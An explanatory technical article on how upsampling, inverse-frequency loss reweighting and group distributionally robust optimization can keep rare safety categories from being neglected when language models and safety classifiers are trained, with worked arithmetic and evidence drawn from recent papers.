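# Reweighting and worst-group optimization for rare safety categories in training data

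## Why does ordinary training neglect rare safety rules?

Reweighting and worst-group optimization train a machine-learning model to do well on rare kinds of example as well as common ones. They matter in AI safety because developers want large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to follow many safety rules, but may have thousands of training examples for one rule and a few dozen for another. Upsampling shows the model the rare examples more often. Loss reweighting makes each rare example count for more. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, shifts the emphasis during training towards whichever kind of example the model currently handles worst. The case for all three methods starts with how ordinary training adds up the model's errors.

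A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. In safety training, which comes afterwards, developers collect prompts, pair each one with the response they want, and adjust the model until it responds that way. For example, if a user asks where witnesses live in order to threaten them, developers want the model to refuse. Many developers also write a specification, a document whose clauses each state one rule, and group their examples into safety categories such as self-harm or privacy. A category may cover one clause or several.

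In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) pooled 529,816 harmful prompts from 18 sources. Removing near-duplicates left 40,961, which they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort into eight categories, each with its own written policy. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, received each prompt with the matching policy and wrote out its reasoning and an answer, which GPT-4o then graded. Only 2,368 examples earned full marks, and the researchers cut those to 1,000, discarding from the largest categories and sources first. The final set was still uneven because some categories had too few good examples to begin with. A category's size also depends in part on how its boundaries are drawn, which is partly a matter of judgement. For example, GPT-4o put a request for a deceptive email to steal banking details under privacy, where "illicit behaviour" would have been just as natural.

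### The arithmetic of the average

Training needs a number, the loss, that measures how far the model is from the desired response. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, use the standard form to train a safety classifier, a separate model that labels prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. For a prompt $x$ and a desired output $y$, the loss is

$$\ell(x, y; \theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

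where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the desired output. The less probable the model finds the right output, the larger the loss. Average-loss training, which the technical literature calls empirical risk minimization or ERM, looks for the parameters that minimize the mean over all $N$ examples:

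$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Now sort the same examples into categories. If category $k$ has $n_k$ examples and a mean loss of $L_k$, the formula becomes

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\, L_k(\theta)$$

In ordinary training, each category's weight is its share of the data. That share depends on how many examples the developer happened to collect, regardless of how much the rule matters.

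Suppose a developer has 10,000 safety examples in 20 categories, and one category has only 50 while the other 19 average about 524 each. The small category carries 0.5% of the weight, so it supplies 0.5% of the total loss if all categories start with a similar mean loss. Training also proceeds in small steps, each of which adjusts the model to reduce the loss on a random batch of, say, 64 examples. The chance that a batch contains nothing from the small category is 0.995^64, or about 73%. One pass through the data takes about 156 batches, and only about 43 of them contain any examples from that category.

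Infrequent correction does harm mainly when categories require conflicting changes to the model, as they sometimes do. Suppose the 50 examples concern self-harm and call for a supportive reply with details of where to get help, while most other categories call for a flat refusal. Cutting the small category's mean loss by 1 lowers the overall average by 0.005, and so does cutting the mean loss of everything else by about 0.005. Average-loss training can therefore favor a parameter change that makes flat refusals very slightly more reliable and supportive replies much worse.

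The 0.5% is the rare examples' weight, but their share of the loss changes during training. If the mean loss falls to 0.1 on the common examples but stays at 2 on the 50 rare ones, the rare ones make up about 9% of the total loss. Repeated passes can therefore teach a rare rule eventually, if the model has enough capacity. Response length also matters because the loss sums over tokens, so a category whose desired responses are one-line refusals tends to contribute less than its share of examples would suggest.

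The same arithmetic applies to test scores. If a test has the same proportions as the training data, a model that responds correctly to 98% of prompts in each of the 19 larger categories and fails every prompt in the small one has an average score of 97.5%. That is half a point lower than if it had handled the small category as well as the rest. Weighting all 20 categories equally lowers the score to 93.1%. Worst-category performance, the score on the category where the model does worst, is zero.

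In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) found such a gap when they tested more than 20 language models as content moderators, partly on 1,400 texts, many of which broke several rules at once. Their measure, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed violations and false alarms. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 when they pooled all the labels and 0.54 when they weighted each category equally. The most common label, insult, appeared 575 times and the rarest, drug abuse, 34 times. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to alignment techniques that favour frequent violations. They may be right, but their counts come from the test set, and Gemini's training data may have had a quite different mix of examples. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes how models also lose or distort facts that appear rarely in their training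 text, and how common evaluation practices obscure the loss.

Refusing more requests isn't enough by itself because it can lead to over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests, which often resemble harmful ones. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) takes the example "How to kill a Python program?" from a standard test. A model that does well on its test may also do badly under distribution shift, when the data it is later used on differs from its training data.

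### Three kinds of rarity

A safety rule may have few training examples, seldom come up in use, or take up little space in the written specification. A rule can be rare in one of these senses and common in the others, though people tend to confuse them.

Only the number of training examples enters the formula directly, and for a given kind of example that number can be small even in a very large dataset. Liu and colleagues assembled a training set of 811,897 examples, sampling by category to keep the most common of nine risk types from crowding out the rare ones. Even so, only 10,972 examples, or 1.35%, are attacks, meaning prompts that use a trick to get a model past its rules.

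A model can follow a safety rule well even if users rarely trigger it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-harm makes up 0.05% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, while sexual content makes up 5.93%. Yet Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 84.8% of those about sexual content. Rarely used rules still matter because models answer billions of queries a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), and 0.05% of a billion is half a million.

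The amount of space each category gets in the specification follows yet another pattern. In the policy behind a family of safety classifiers, described in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), copyright has its own entry, while defamation, hate speech, harassment and extremism are listed together under "unethical acts". This could matter a good deal if a developer generated training examples directly from the policy, because a one-word item gives the generator little detail to use. But developers can correct for this. The Qwen Team broke the policy into finer topics and collected starting prompts for each category before asking language models to write more.

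A rule that is rare in all three senses may still be easy to learn. A few dozen examples might be enough if the forbidden requests are distinctive and the right response is always the same, whereas a rule that depends on who is asking and why could need thousands. The total number of examples is also a poor guide to how safely a model will respond. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 examples, an average of 125 for each of eight categories, to raise an 8-billion-parameter model's rate of safe responses from 55.7% to 94.6% across four tests. On a smaller model, their 1,000 examples brought the rate to 90.3%, while 40,000 examples from an earlier dataset brought it to only 71.3%. Because these rates are averages, one badly learned category could go unnoticed.

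### How uneven the datasets are

In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) counted how many requests ten earlier safety datasets contained on each topic. They merged the datasets' topic lists into one taxonomy, used GPT-4 to assign each request to a category, and had four of the researchers review the requests that fit no category. They revised the taxonomy until it settled at 44 categories. Hacking, fraud, sexual content and the promotion of social stereotypes were heavily over-represented. Self-harm, violations of personal information and animal-related crimes were scarce, and self-harm had about a third as many requests as fraud.

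All ten were test sets, so the audit is better evidence of what safety researchers thought to test for before 2024 than of what any company trains on. Some test prompts do end up in training. The pool that Wang and colleagues started from includes at least five of the datasets that Xie and colleagues used, but those five contributed only 1,000 of its 529,816 prompts.

The datasets also did not match what users ask for. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) drew harmful prompts from a large collection of real chats and found them heavily concentrated in hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation, rather than in fraud and hacking, which were prominent in the test sets.

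Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 20 datasets separately for Hausa, Swahili and French. They found no native-language coverage of self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. This scarcity is more severe than the kind Xie and colleagues measured, because a category can have many examples in total but none in a particular language. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only known, predefined risks and only 72 state which risks they do not cover. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) shows part of OpenAI's own distribution, in which more than half of the safety-related prompts fall into one category, "illicit".

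### Does scarcity mean worse behaviour?

An uneven dataset does not prove that a model behaves worse in the categories with few examples. Xie and colleagues also tested 56 models with ten prompts in each of their 44 categories, so one answer moves a category's score by ten points. Claude 2.0 and 2.1 refused almost everything in the first 24 categories, which include self-harm, personal information and animal-related crimes, topics that the older datasets had neglected. Some of the differences between categories reflect policy more than data. For instance, GPT-4o mostly answered requests for advice on adult content, which OpenAI's May 2024 specification permits.

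Cases where training omits a category entirely are more informative, and several involve copyright. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), language models that received no safety training on copyright did uniformly badly on the copyright prompts in HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports the same weakness and names a lack of decent copyright examples as the likely cause. But larger models with full safety training also did badly on those prompts, so the prompts themselves, or the rules the models were following, may be part of the problem. Both papers leave copyright out of their results, so their overall harm rates don't reflect this known weakness.

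The penalty for missing training data looks smaller for a classifier. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained a small Russian and English safety classifier and tested it on three topics that had no training class of their own. On requests, it scored an F1 of 0.875 for military conflict, its lowest on any topic, and 0.885 for copyright, also among its four lowest. We would expect low scores like these if missing data hurts performance, though neither score is drastically low. Recognizing a request for copyrighted text is also a different task from declining to produce it, and may well be easier.

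Models can also follow a safety rule more reliably for some groups of people than for others. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) tested attacks aimed at 16 minority groups and found that models protected some groups much better than others, in both languages tested and across model sizes. The gaps were wider in larger models. Further training aimed at the problem narrowed them, which suggests that the neglect comes at least partly from what the models were trained on.

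The most direct evidence that proportions matter comes from Qwen3Guard, whose developers compared a training set split evenly between safe and unsafe examples with one that had double the proportion of safe examples. The second set produced a more permissive classifier, which moved some borderline cases from unsafe to safe. The comparison doesn't show what happens when the balance between kinds of harm changes, which is what a developer with 50 self-harm examples needs to know.

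## How do upsampling and loss reweighting work?

A developer with 50 self-harm examples can change the balance without writing any new ones. Loss reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight that depends on its category, so that training minimizes

$$L_w(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{g(i)}\,\ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

where $g(i)$ is the category of example $i$. The usual choice is the inverse-frequency weight

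$$w_g = \frac{N}{G \cdot n_g}$$

where $N$ is the number of all examples, $G$ the number of categories and $n_g$ the size of category $g$. As Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, this choice cancels out the category's share of the data. A category with mean loss $L_g$ used to count for $n_g/N$ of the total. Multiplying by $w_g$ leaves $1/G$, whatever the category's size:

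$$L_w(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

In the earlier case of 10,000 examples in 20 categories, the rare category has 50 examples. If the other 19 categories are equal in size, each has about 524. The rare category gets a weight of 10,000/(20 × 50) = 10, and the others get about 0.95. This raises the rare category's share of the total weight from 0.5% to 5%, the same as every other category's.

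Upsampling achieves the same result by changing which examples the model sees. For each slot in a batch, the training code picks one of the 20 categories at random, then an example from that category. Over an epoch of 10,000 draws, the rare category comes up about 500 times, so each of its 50 examples appears about 10 times. A common example appears 0.95 times on average, and about 38% of the common examples don't appear in a given epoch.

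The two methods push the model in the same direction on average. The gradient of an example's loss, written $\nabla\ell$, describes how the loss changes with each parameter, and training moves the parameters against it. Under reweighting, a randomly drawn example comes from category $g$ with probability $n_g/N$ and has its gradient multiplied by $w_g$. Under upsampling, it comes from category $g$ with probability $1/G$ and keeps its gradient as it is. The expected gradients are therefore

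$$\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\, w_g \nabla L_g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_g \nabla L_g \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_g \frac{1}{G}\nabla L_g$$

which are equal. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, prove the same for a whole family of sampling schemes. If training computed the gradient over the entire dataset before every step, it wouldn't matter which method a developer used.

### Where the two methods differ

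In practice, training uses small batches, and their contents differ greatly between the two methods. Under reweighting, about 73% of 64-example batches contain nothing from the rare category, and when a rare example appears, its gradient is ten times its normal size. Upsampling leaves only about 4% of batches without a rare example, and the average batch has three.

An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, calculate how each method affects the variance of the gradient. If a category makes up a share $f$ of the data and should make up a share $a$, its squared gradient is multiplied by $a$ in the variance under resampling and by $a^2/f$ under reweighting. For the rare category here, those factors are 0.05 and 0.5.

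With more noise, training is stable only with smaller steps. An and colleagues illustrate this with a one-parameter model that has two possible solutions, one better than the other. Their stability conditions simplify to a maximum learning rate (the size of each step) of 2 under resampling and $2/w$ under reweighting, where $w$ is the weight on the group that favours the better solution. In their simulation $w$ was 6, so the limit under reweighting was 1/3. At a learning rate of 0.5, reweighted training started next to the better solution but soon ended up at the worse one, while resampled training stayed near the better one. The simulation used one example per step, and larger batches would average away some of the noise.

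The difference also shows up in larger models. Li and colleagues trained a translation model on 56 million English–Czech examples and 600,000 English–Romanian ones. The variance in gradient size between batches was 2.25 with reweighting and 0.62 with upsampling. Upsampling learned faster, especially when the balancing was strong, but it also overfit the Romanian data sooner. Given enough training, the two methods reached the same loss on new examples.

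The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, can also cancel part of a loss weight's effect. Language-model training mostly uses Adam or a close relative, which divides each parameter's step by a running measure of how large its recent gradients have been. If only the rare examples affect a parameter, multiplying its gradients by 10 also multiplies the divisor by 10, so its steps stay about the same size. Upsampling still affects such a parameter because it receives a gradient in 96% of batches instead of 27%. Most parameters respond to many categories, so the cancellation is usually partial.

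An and colleagues' experiments with Adam fit this account. They trained a small network to predict which bank customers would open a deposit account, with about eight refusals for every acceptance. The probability that the network ranked a random acceptance above a random refusal was 0.928 with no correction, 0.931 with reweighting and 0.952 with upsampling. In a test on predicting house prices, upsampling cut the squared error by 23% and reweighting by 10% to 13%. These experiments used small networks and tables of numbers, so the size of the gap may not carry over to language models.

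An adaptive optimizer alone doesn't fix the original neglect of the minority. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) reports image-classification experiments with AdamW, a variant of Adam, in which the minority still caught up late. When the minority was 1% of the data, the extra training needed to catch up ranged from 220% to 465% across five networks.

*Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) uses an extra weight meant to correct directly for rare appearances, which shrinks as a category appears in more batches. At full strength, this would multiply the rare category's weight by about 3.5 relative to the others in the running case. But inverse-frequency weights already equalize the expected gradient, so multiplying them by this factor would give the rare category about 16% of the total weight, three times an equal share.

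### What a weighted dataset is worth

Unequal weights make a dataset behave like a smaller one. Suppose that some quantity $x$, such as the loss, varies independently from example to example with variance $\sigma^2$. The weighted average $\sum w_i x_i / \sum w_i$ then has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$, while a plain average of $n$ examples has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective sample size:

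$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the running case, the weights sum to 10,000 and their squares sum to about 14,070, of which the 50 rare examples contribute 5,000. The effective sample size is 10,000²/14,070, or about 7,100, so the weighted average is as imprecise as if the developer had discarded 29% of the data. If the rare category had only five examples, each would have a weight of 100 and the effective sample size would fall to about 1,700.

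The effective sample size of 7,100 describes the average over the whole dataset, and most of that precision comes from common examples. The rare category still has only 50 distinct examples. Because they all carry the same weight, the category's own effective sample size is 50, whatever that weight is. If none of the 50 mentions eating disorders, for instance, repeating each one ten times won't add that topic.

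### How many repetitions are too many?

A model can easily memorize 50 examples. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), LaBonte, Hill and colleagues trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to label online comments as toxic or not. One label was nearly eight times as common as the other. They balanced the labels by upsampling or by reweighting, then measured accuracy on the worst of four groups, defined by the label and by whether the comment mentioned an identity such as a religion. With both methods, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training until it was no better than without balancing.

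LaBonte and colleagues attribute the damage to overfitting on the few examples that were repeated or weighted most. They trained until the model fit its data almost perfectly, and stopping earlier seemed to prevent much of the damage. A related problem with large networks is that loss weights can lose their effect once the model fits every training example.

Evidence on how much repetition language models tolerate comes from outside safety training, and the results vary a lot. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) mixed repeated specialist text into general web text. About five repetitions worked best for mathematics, and fewer for code, Wikipedia and medical text. The best number of repetitions hardly depended on the amount of distinct specialist text. However, even the smallest specialist set they tested was 2.5% of the training budget, five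 times the rare category's share here.

Fine-tuning, the later stage that includes most safety training, can often tolerate more repetition. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found no overfitting up to 64 repetitions. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) held the number of training steps fixed and compared many passes over a few worked solutions with one pass over many. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39% on maths and science tests after 32 passes over 1,600 examples, compared with 17% after one pass over 51,200. But a 4-billion-parameter model peaked at 29% after 8 passes and fell to 12% after 128. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, describes serious overfitting by the fourth and fifth passes.

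With upsampling, each rare example would appear about 30 times over three epochs. That is within some of these limits and far beyond others, so the developer would have to test the model on examples kept out of training. A category of 50 examples has few to spare. Holding back 10 leaves 40 for training, and each test answer then changes the score by ten percentage points.

### Other ways to set the weights

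Full inverse-frequency weighting gives every category equal importance, however large the weights must be. Developers often want something milder or have a different goal. The table shows what some common schemes would do in the running case.

| Scheme | Weight of a rare example relative to a common one | Rare category's share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 1 | 0.5% | 10,000 |
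| Square-root weights | 3.2 | 1.6% | 9,800 |
| Inverse frequency, capped at 5 | 5.2 | 2.6% | 9,200 |
| Full inverse frequency | 10.5 | 5% | 7,100 |
| Discarding down to 50 per category | 1 | 5% | 1,000 |

**Weight clipping** caps the weights to limit how much damage any single example can do. This matters most for tiny categories, where the formula can produce weights in the hundreds. The equivalent for upsampling is a cap on repetitions. For example, UniMax, which *Upsample or Upweight?* uses for comparison, samples rare languages heavily and drops each one after a fixed number of passes over its data.

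**Softened weights** use a power of inverse frequency, $w_g \propto n_g^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 (average-loss training) and 1 (full balancing). They are a compromise for developers who want to help rare categories without giving up much on common ones. The sampling version usually appears as a temperature $\tau$, as in *Using Temperature Sampling to Effectively Train Robot Learning Policies on Imbalanced Datasets* (2025):

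$$p_g = \frac{n_g^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{j} n_j^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 samples categories in proportion to their size, a temperature of 2 samples them in proportion to the square root of their size, and a very high temperature samples them all equally. The temperature can also follow a preset schedule. In the robotics work, it rises from 1 to 5, so most of the upsampling comes late. The translation researchers started at 5 and then dropped to 1 to avoid overfitting. Compared with proportional sampling, their schedule raised translation quality for low-resource languages by 3.1 points on BLEU, a standard measure, and lowered it by 0.2 points for high-resource languages. Group DRO instead adjusts the weights during training according to the losses.

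**Discarding common data** shrinks every category to the size of the smallest. Training then takes less compute and avoids repetition, but here it would throw away 90% of the examples. Stromberg and colleagues prove that discarding and reweighting give the same result with unlimited data, but in their experiments discarding gave more variable results. Discarding can also remove small groups within the large categories. When LaBonte and colleagues cut back a large class of bird photographs, they also cut its few pictures of land birds over water, and accuracy on those fell. A developer who trims the fraud category could lose its only Swahili examples in the same way. On the toxic comments, LaBonte and colleagues got their best results by discarding common examples until the ratio was 3 to 1, then upsampling the rare ones until the classes were balanced.

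**Severity weights** account for how much harm a failure would do. Inverse-frequency weighting doesn't, so it gives 50 examples about song lyrics the same weight as 50 about nerve agents. If the goal is to reduce expected harm, the weight should be proportional to $a_g s_g / f_g$, where $a_g$ is how often the category comes up in use, $s_g$ is the harm from a typical failure and $f_g$ is the category's share of the training data. Suppose the rare category makes up 0.5% of the training data but only 0.1% of safety-related requests in use. Matching use alone would give it a weight of 0.2, below its original weight of 1. If a failure there is also 100 times as harmful as elsewhere, the weight becomes 20. The result depends heavily on the severity estimate, and people may reasonably disagree about that by a factor of ten or more.

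### Wrong labels and overlapping categories

Giving rare examples a large weight also increases the effect of any mistakes in them. If 5 of the 50 rare examples have the wrong desired response, such as a refusal where the model should give a supportive reply, those five together carry as much weight as 52 common examples. With upsampling, the model sees each of the five ten times per epoch. Some mistakes of this kind could teach the model to refuse harmless requests.

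Wrong category tags also dilute the weight given to a rare category, even at small error rates. Suppose the sorting model wrongly tags 1% of the common examples as self-harm. That adds about 100 examples, so the category appears to hold 150 and its weight drops from 10 to 3.3. Two thirds of the category's total weight then goes to examples about something else, and the genuine self-harm examples end up with 1.7% of the overall weight instead of 5%. In a simplified model with two kinds of tag, Stromberg and colleagues prove that reweighting and discarding both get steadily worse as tags become less reliable. When half the tags are wrong, they do no better than average-loss training. In tests on photographs of faces, a method that ignored the tags was already ahead when 10% of them were wrong.

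Safety data probably contains many disputed labels. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. The new labels matched the originals on 72% of prompts, and the annotators often disagreed with each other. Agreement should be higher across the whole dataset, because the researchers picked prompts that were hard for a classifier, but borderline prompts are the ones a developer most needs to get right.

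The problem is worse for methods that find neglected examples by looking for high losses. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, point out that mislabelled examples also have high losses, so these methods select them too. They found that an existing correction for wrong labels worked much less well when the errors were concentrated in minority groups. Their alternative weights each training example by how closely it resembles a small trusted set, which someone must label correctly.

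The inverse-frequency formula also assumes that each example belongs to one category. A request for an ex-partner's address that mentions suicide belongs under both privacy and self-harm. It gets a weight of 0.95 if the developer files it under privacy, 10 if under self-harm, and about 11 if it counts fully towards both. If the developer creates a category for the overlap and finds only three examples, each gets a weight of about 159. Splitting categories more finely can therefore produce very large weights without adding any information.

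When categories overlap, upsampling one also adds examples of the others. If 30 of the 50 self-harm examples also involve privacy, the 500 self-harm draws in each epoch include about 300 privacy examples. In the moderation test by Dong and colleagues, 81% of the rule-breaking texts had more than one label. The researchers created many of these by merging shorter texts, so the share may well be lower in ordinary use.

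### Balancing in a current safety classifier

Liu and colleagues, who released the safety classifier DT-Guard in July 2026, balanced its training data in two ways but did most of the cleaning first. This order is sensible because giving a mislabelled example more weight also increases the effect of its error. The researchers began with 1.9 million examples, had a language model relabel them, and kept those whose new label matched the old one. The model labelled the rest three more times. Experts checked unanimous corrections, and examples with split votes were labelled "borderline". This left 1,121,574 examples.

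They then cut the set to 811,897 examples, aiming for a ratio of roughly 5.5 safe to 4 unsafe to 0.5 borderline, with enough safe examples to limit over-refusal. They also wanted to sample across the nine risk types mentioned earlier, where discrimination and illegal activities are common and politically sensitive content is sparse. This is a mild form of discarding common data, since it removed 28% of the examples and left the risk types unequal.

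DT-Guard averages an F1 of 0.878 across 17 tests of prompts and responses, against 0.858 for the best competing classifier, which is twice its size. But Liu and colleagues didn't test the balancing on its own. Their comparisons vary the labels for user intent, the use of written reasoning and the later rounds of training. They don't compare their baseline, which scores 0.851, with a version trained on unbalanced data. They also report scores by test and not by risk type, so we can't tell how much the sparse types improved, if at all.

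The closest test of the balancing is a later stage that upsamples examples the model got wrong three times out of three. Average F1 rose from 0.860 to 0.864, but this stage chose examples by difficulty instead of rarity and also trained on written reasoning. Some individual benchmarks changed more than the average. F1 rose from 0.702 to 0.818 on SORRY-Bench and fell from 0.936 to 0.867 on XSTest, which includes many harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A direct test would train the same model on 811,897 examples drawn at random from the 1,121,574 and compare it with the balanced version on each of the nine risk types.

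## How does group DRO choose its weights?

Group DRO adjusts its weights during training as each group's loss changes, so it can respond if the model learns a rare category easily and struggles with a common one. Inverse-frequency weights can't do this because a developer sets them before training. Later work on language models builds on the version of group DRO in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, by Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019).

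### The objective

Group DRO minimizes the largest of the category losses:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

The size of a category no longer matters. A category with fifty examples determines the whole objective if its mean loss is the highest, and has no effect on it otherwise.

The method's name comes from a second way of writing the same objective. Suppose that nobody knows in what proportions users will send the different kinds of request. If $q_g$ is the share of category $g$, the model's expected loss is $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$. Distributionally robust training minimizes this loss for whichever mixture is worst for the model:

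$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

where the shares $q_g$ can't be negative and must add up to 1.

The two versions are equal because a weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it. If three categories have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2, an even mixture has a loss of 0.6. A mixture with 80% from the third category and 10% from each of the others has a loss of 1.02. Only a mixture containing just the third category reaches 1.2. The worst mixture is therefore a single category, unless several tie for the highest loss. This result holds for changes in the proportions of the listed categories, but not for new kinds of request.

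A toy example shows how group DRO's solution differs from those of the earlier methods. Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ sets how a model responds, from a flat refusal at 0 to a supportive reply at 1. The loss is $\theta^2$ on the common categories and $2(1-\theta)^2$ on self-harm.

| Training method | $\theta$ | Loss on common categories | Loss on self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, with self-harm at 0.5% of the data | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1.96 |
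| Equal weights | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Group DRO | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Equal weights reduce the loss on self-harm so much that the common categories end up with the higher loss. Group DRO stops where the two losses are equal. Fixed weights of 0.59 on the common categories and 0.41 on self-harm would give the same result, but the developer would have to solve the problem first to find them.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights always exist when the loss is convex (roughly, shaped like a single bowl), as it is here. Neural network losses are not convex. They give a non-convex example with two data points in which the best compromise has a worst loss of 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a worst loss of 1.0. So group DRO may have solutions that no fixed weighting can find.

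### The update, step by step

The obvious way to pursue this objective is to train only on the category that currently has the highest loss. But the worst category can change from one step to the next, and Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm of this kind was sometimes unstable. Their own algorithm moves the weights gradually. It starts with a weight $q_g$ for each category, usually equal, and then repeats five steps:

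1. Pick a category at random, with equal chances for all, and draw an example from it.
2. Measure the model's loss $\ell$ on that example.
3. Multiply the category's weight by $\exp(\eta\ell)$, where $\eta$ sets how fast the weights move.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Update the model on the example, with its gradient multiplied by the category's new weight.

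The effect is easiest to see if all the categories go through the third step together. Take the three categories with losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2, give each a weight of one third, and set $\eta$ to 0.5. The multipliers are $e^{0.1} = 1.11$, $e^{0.2} = 1.22$ and $e^{0.6} = 1.82$. Dividing by the sum gives weights of about 0.27, 0.29 and 0.44. If the losses stay the same, the weights continue as follows:

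| Updates | Category with loss 0.2 | Category with loss 0.4 | Category with loss 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

In real training, the losses should change, because the extra weight helps the model improve on the third category. The weights respond with a delay, since they depend on the sum of all past losses. Suppose the third category's loss drops to 0.3 after the second update while the other two stay the same. The second category now has the highest loss, but its weight takes 16 more updates to catch up with the third category's.

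A larger $\eta$ shortens this delay but makes the weights more sensitive to chance. At $\eta = 5$, a single update would put 98% of the weight on the third category. Even at $\eta = 0.5$, one mislabelled example with a loss of 6 would multiply its category's weight by 20 before normalization. Averaging the loss over several examples reduces this noise, but a rare category may have only a few examples in each batch.

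The first step is equivalent to balanced upsampling, and the group weights then multiply its effect, so group DRO can rely far more heavily on a few examples than the fixed schemes do. In the running case of 10,000 examples, suppose the 50 self-harm examples reach a group weight of 0.5, with the other half spread evenly over the remaining examples. Each self-harm example would then have 1% of the total weight, ten times as much as under full inverse-frequency weighting. The effective sample size would be about 200, compared with 7,100 under inverse-frequency weighting.

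For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-category loss of the average of the models produced during training approaches the lowest possible value. After $T$ steps, the expected gap is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Their bound also grows at least in proportion to the number of categories, so going from 5 categories to 20 requires at least 16 times as many steps to guarantee the same gap. Language models' losses aren't convex, so the bound is at best a rough guide for them. In their experiments, the algorithm added less than 5% to the running time.

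### An adjustment for small categories

A low training loss can be misleading for a small category, because the model may have memorized the examples. In the bird photographs that Sagawa and colleagues used, the smallest group had 56 training images, about as many examples as the self-harm category has here. Accuracy on that group was 15.4 percentage points lower on test images than on training images, compared with a gap of 1.0 point for the largest group.

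To allow for this, they add a term to each category's loss that shrinks as the category grows:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of examples in the category and $C$ is a constant that the developer chooses. With $C = 2$, the term adds 0.89 to the loss of a category with 5 examples, 0.28 to one with 50, and 0.09 to one with 524. The category with 50 examples then counts as worse than the one with 524 until its training loss is about 0.2 lower.

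The added term doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so it has no gradient and affects training only by changing the category weights. In average-loss training, it would be a constant and have no effect.

On the bird photographs, the adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On photographs of faces, where the gap between training and test accuracy varied less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. A $C$ that is too large can overcorrect. On the bird photographs, $C = 4$ helped the small groups but hurt the larger ones.

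Choosing $C$ requires held-out examples from every category. Sagawa and colleagues built a validation set for the bird dataset with more balanced groups than the training data, and warn that tuning would be noisier without that balance. With only 10 held-out self-harm examples, a developer couldn't reliably detect a six-point improvement.

### When the worst category can't improve

Group DRO's main weakness is that it raises the weight of a category with a high loss even when training hasn't neglected that category. The loss may be high because the labels contradict each other or because the task is hard.

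Suppose bad labels keep the third category's loss from going below 1.2. Its weight still climbs to 98% after ten updates, which removes most of the pressure on the model to do well on the other two categories. Their losses could rise from 0.2 and 0.4 to 1.1 without making the objective worse, because the largest loss would still be 1.2.

Disputed labels, like the 28% that Ferrao and colleagues' annotators changed, can easily produce a floor of this kind. If the labels in one category flip unpredictably at that rate, even an ideal classifier has an expected loss of about 0.59 on new examples. A large network can get below this on its training data by memorizing the wrong labels, but that is unlikely to improve its predictions on new examples.

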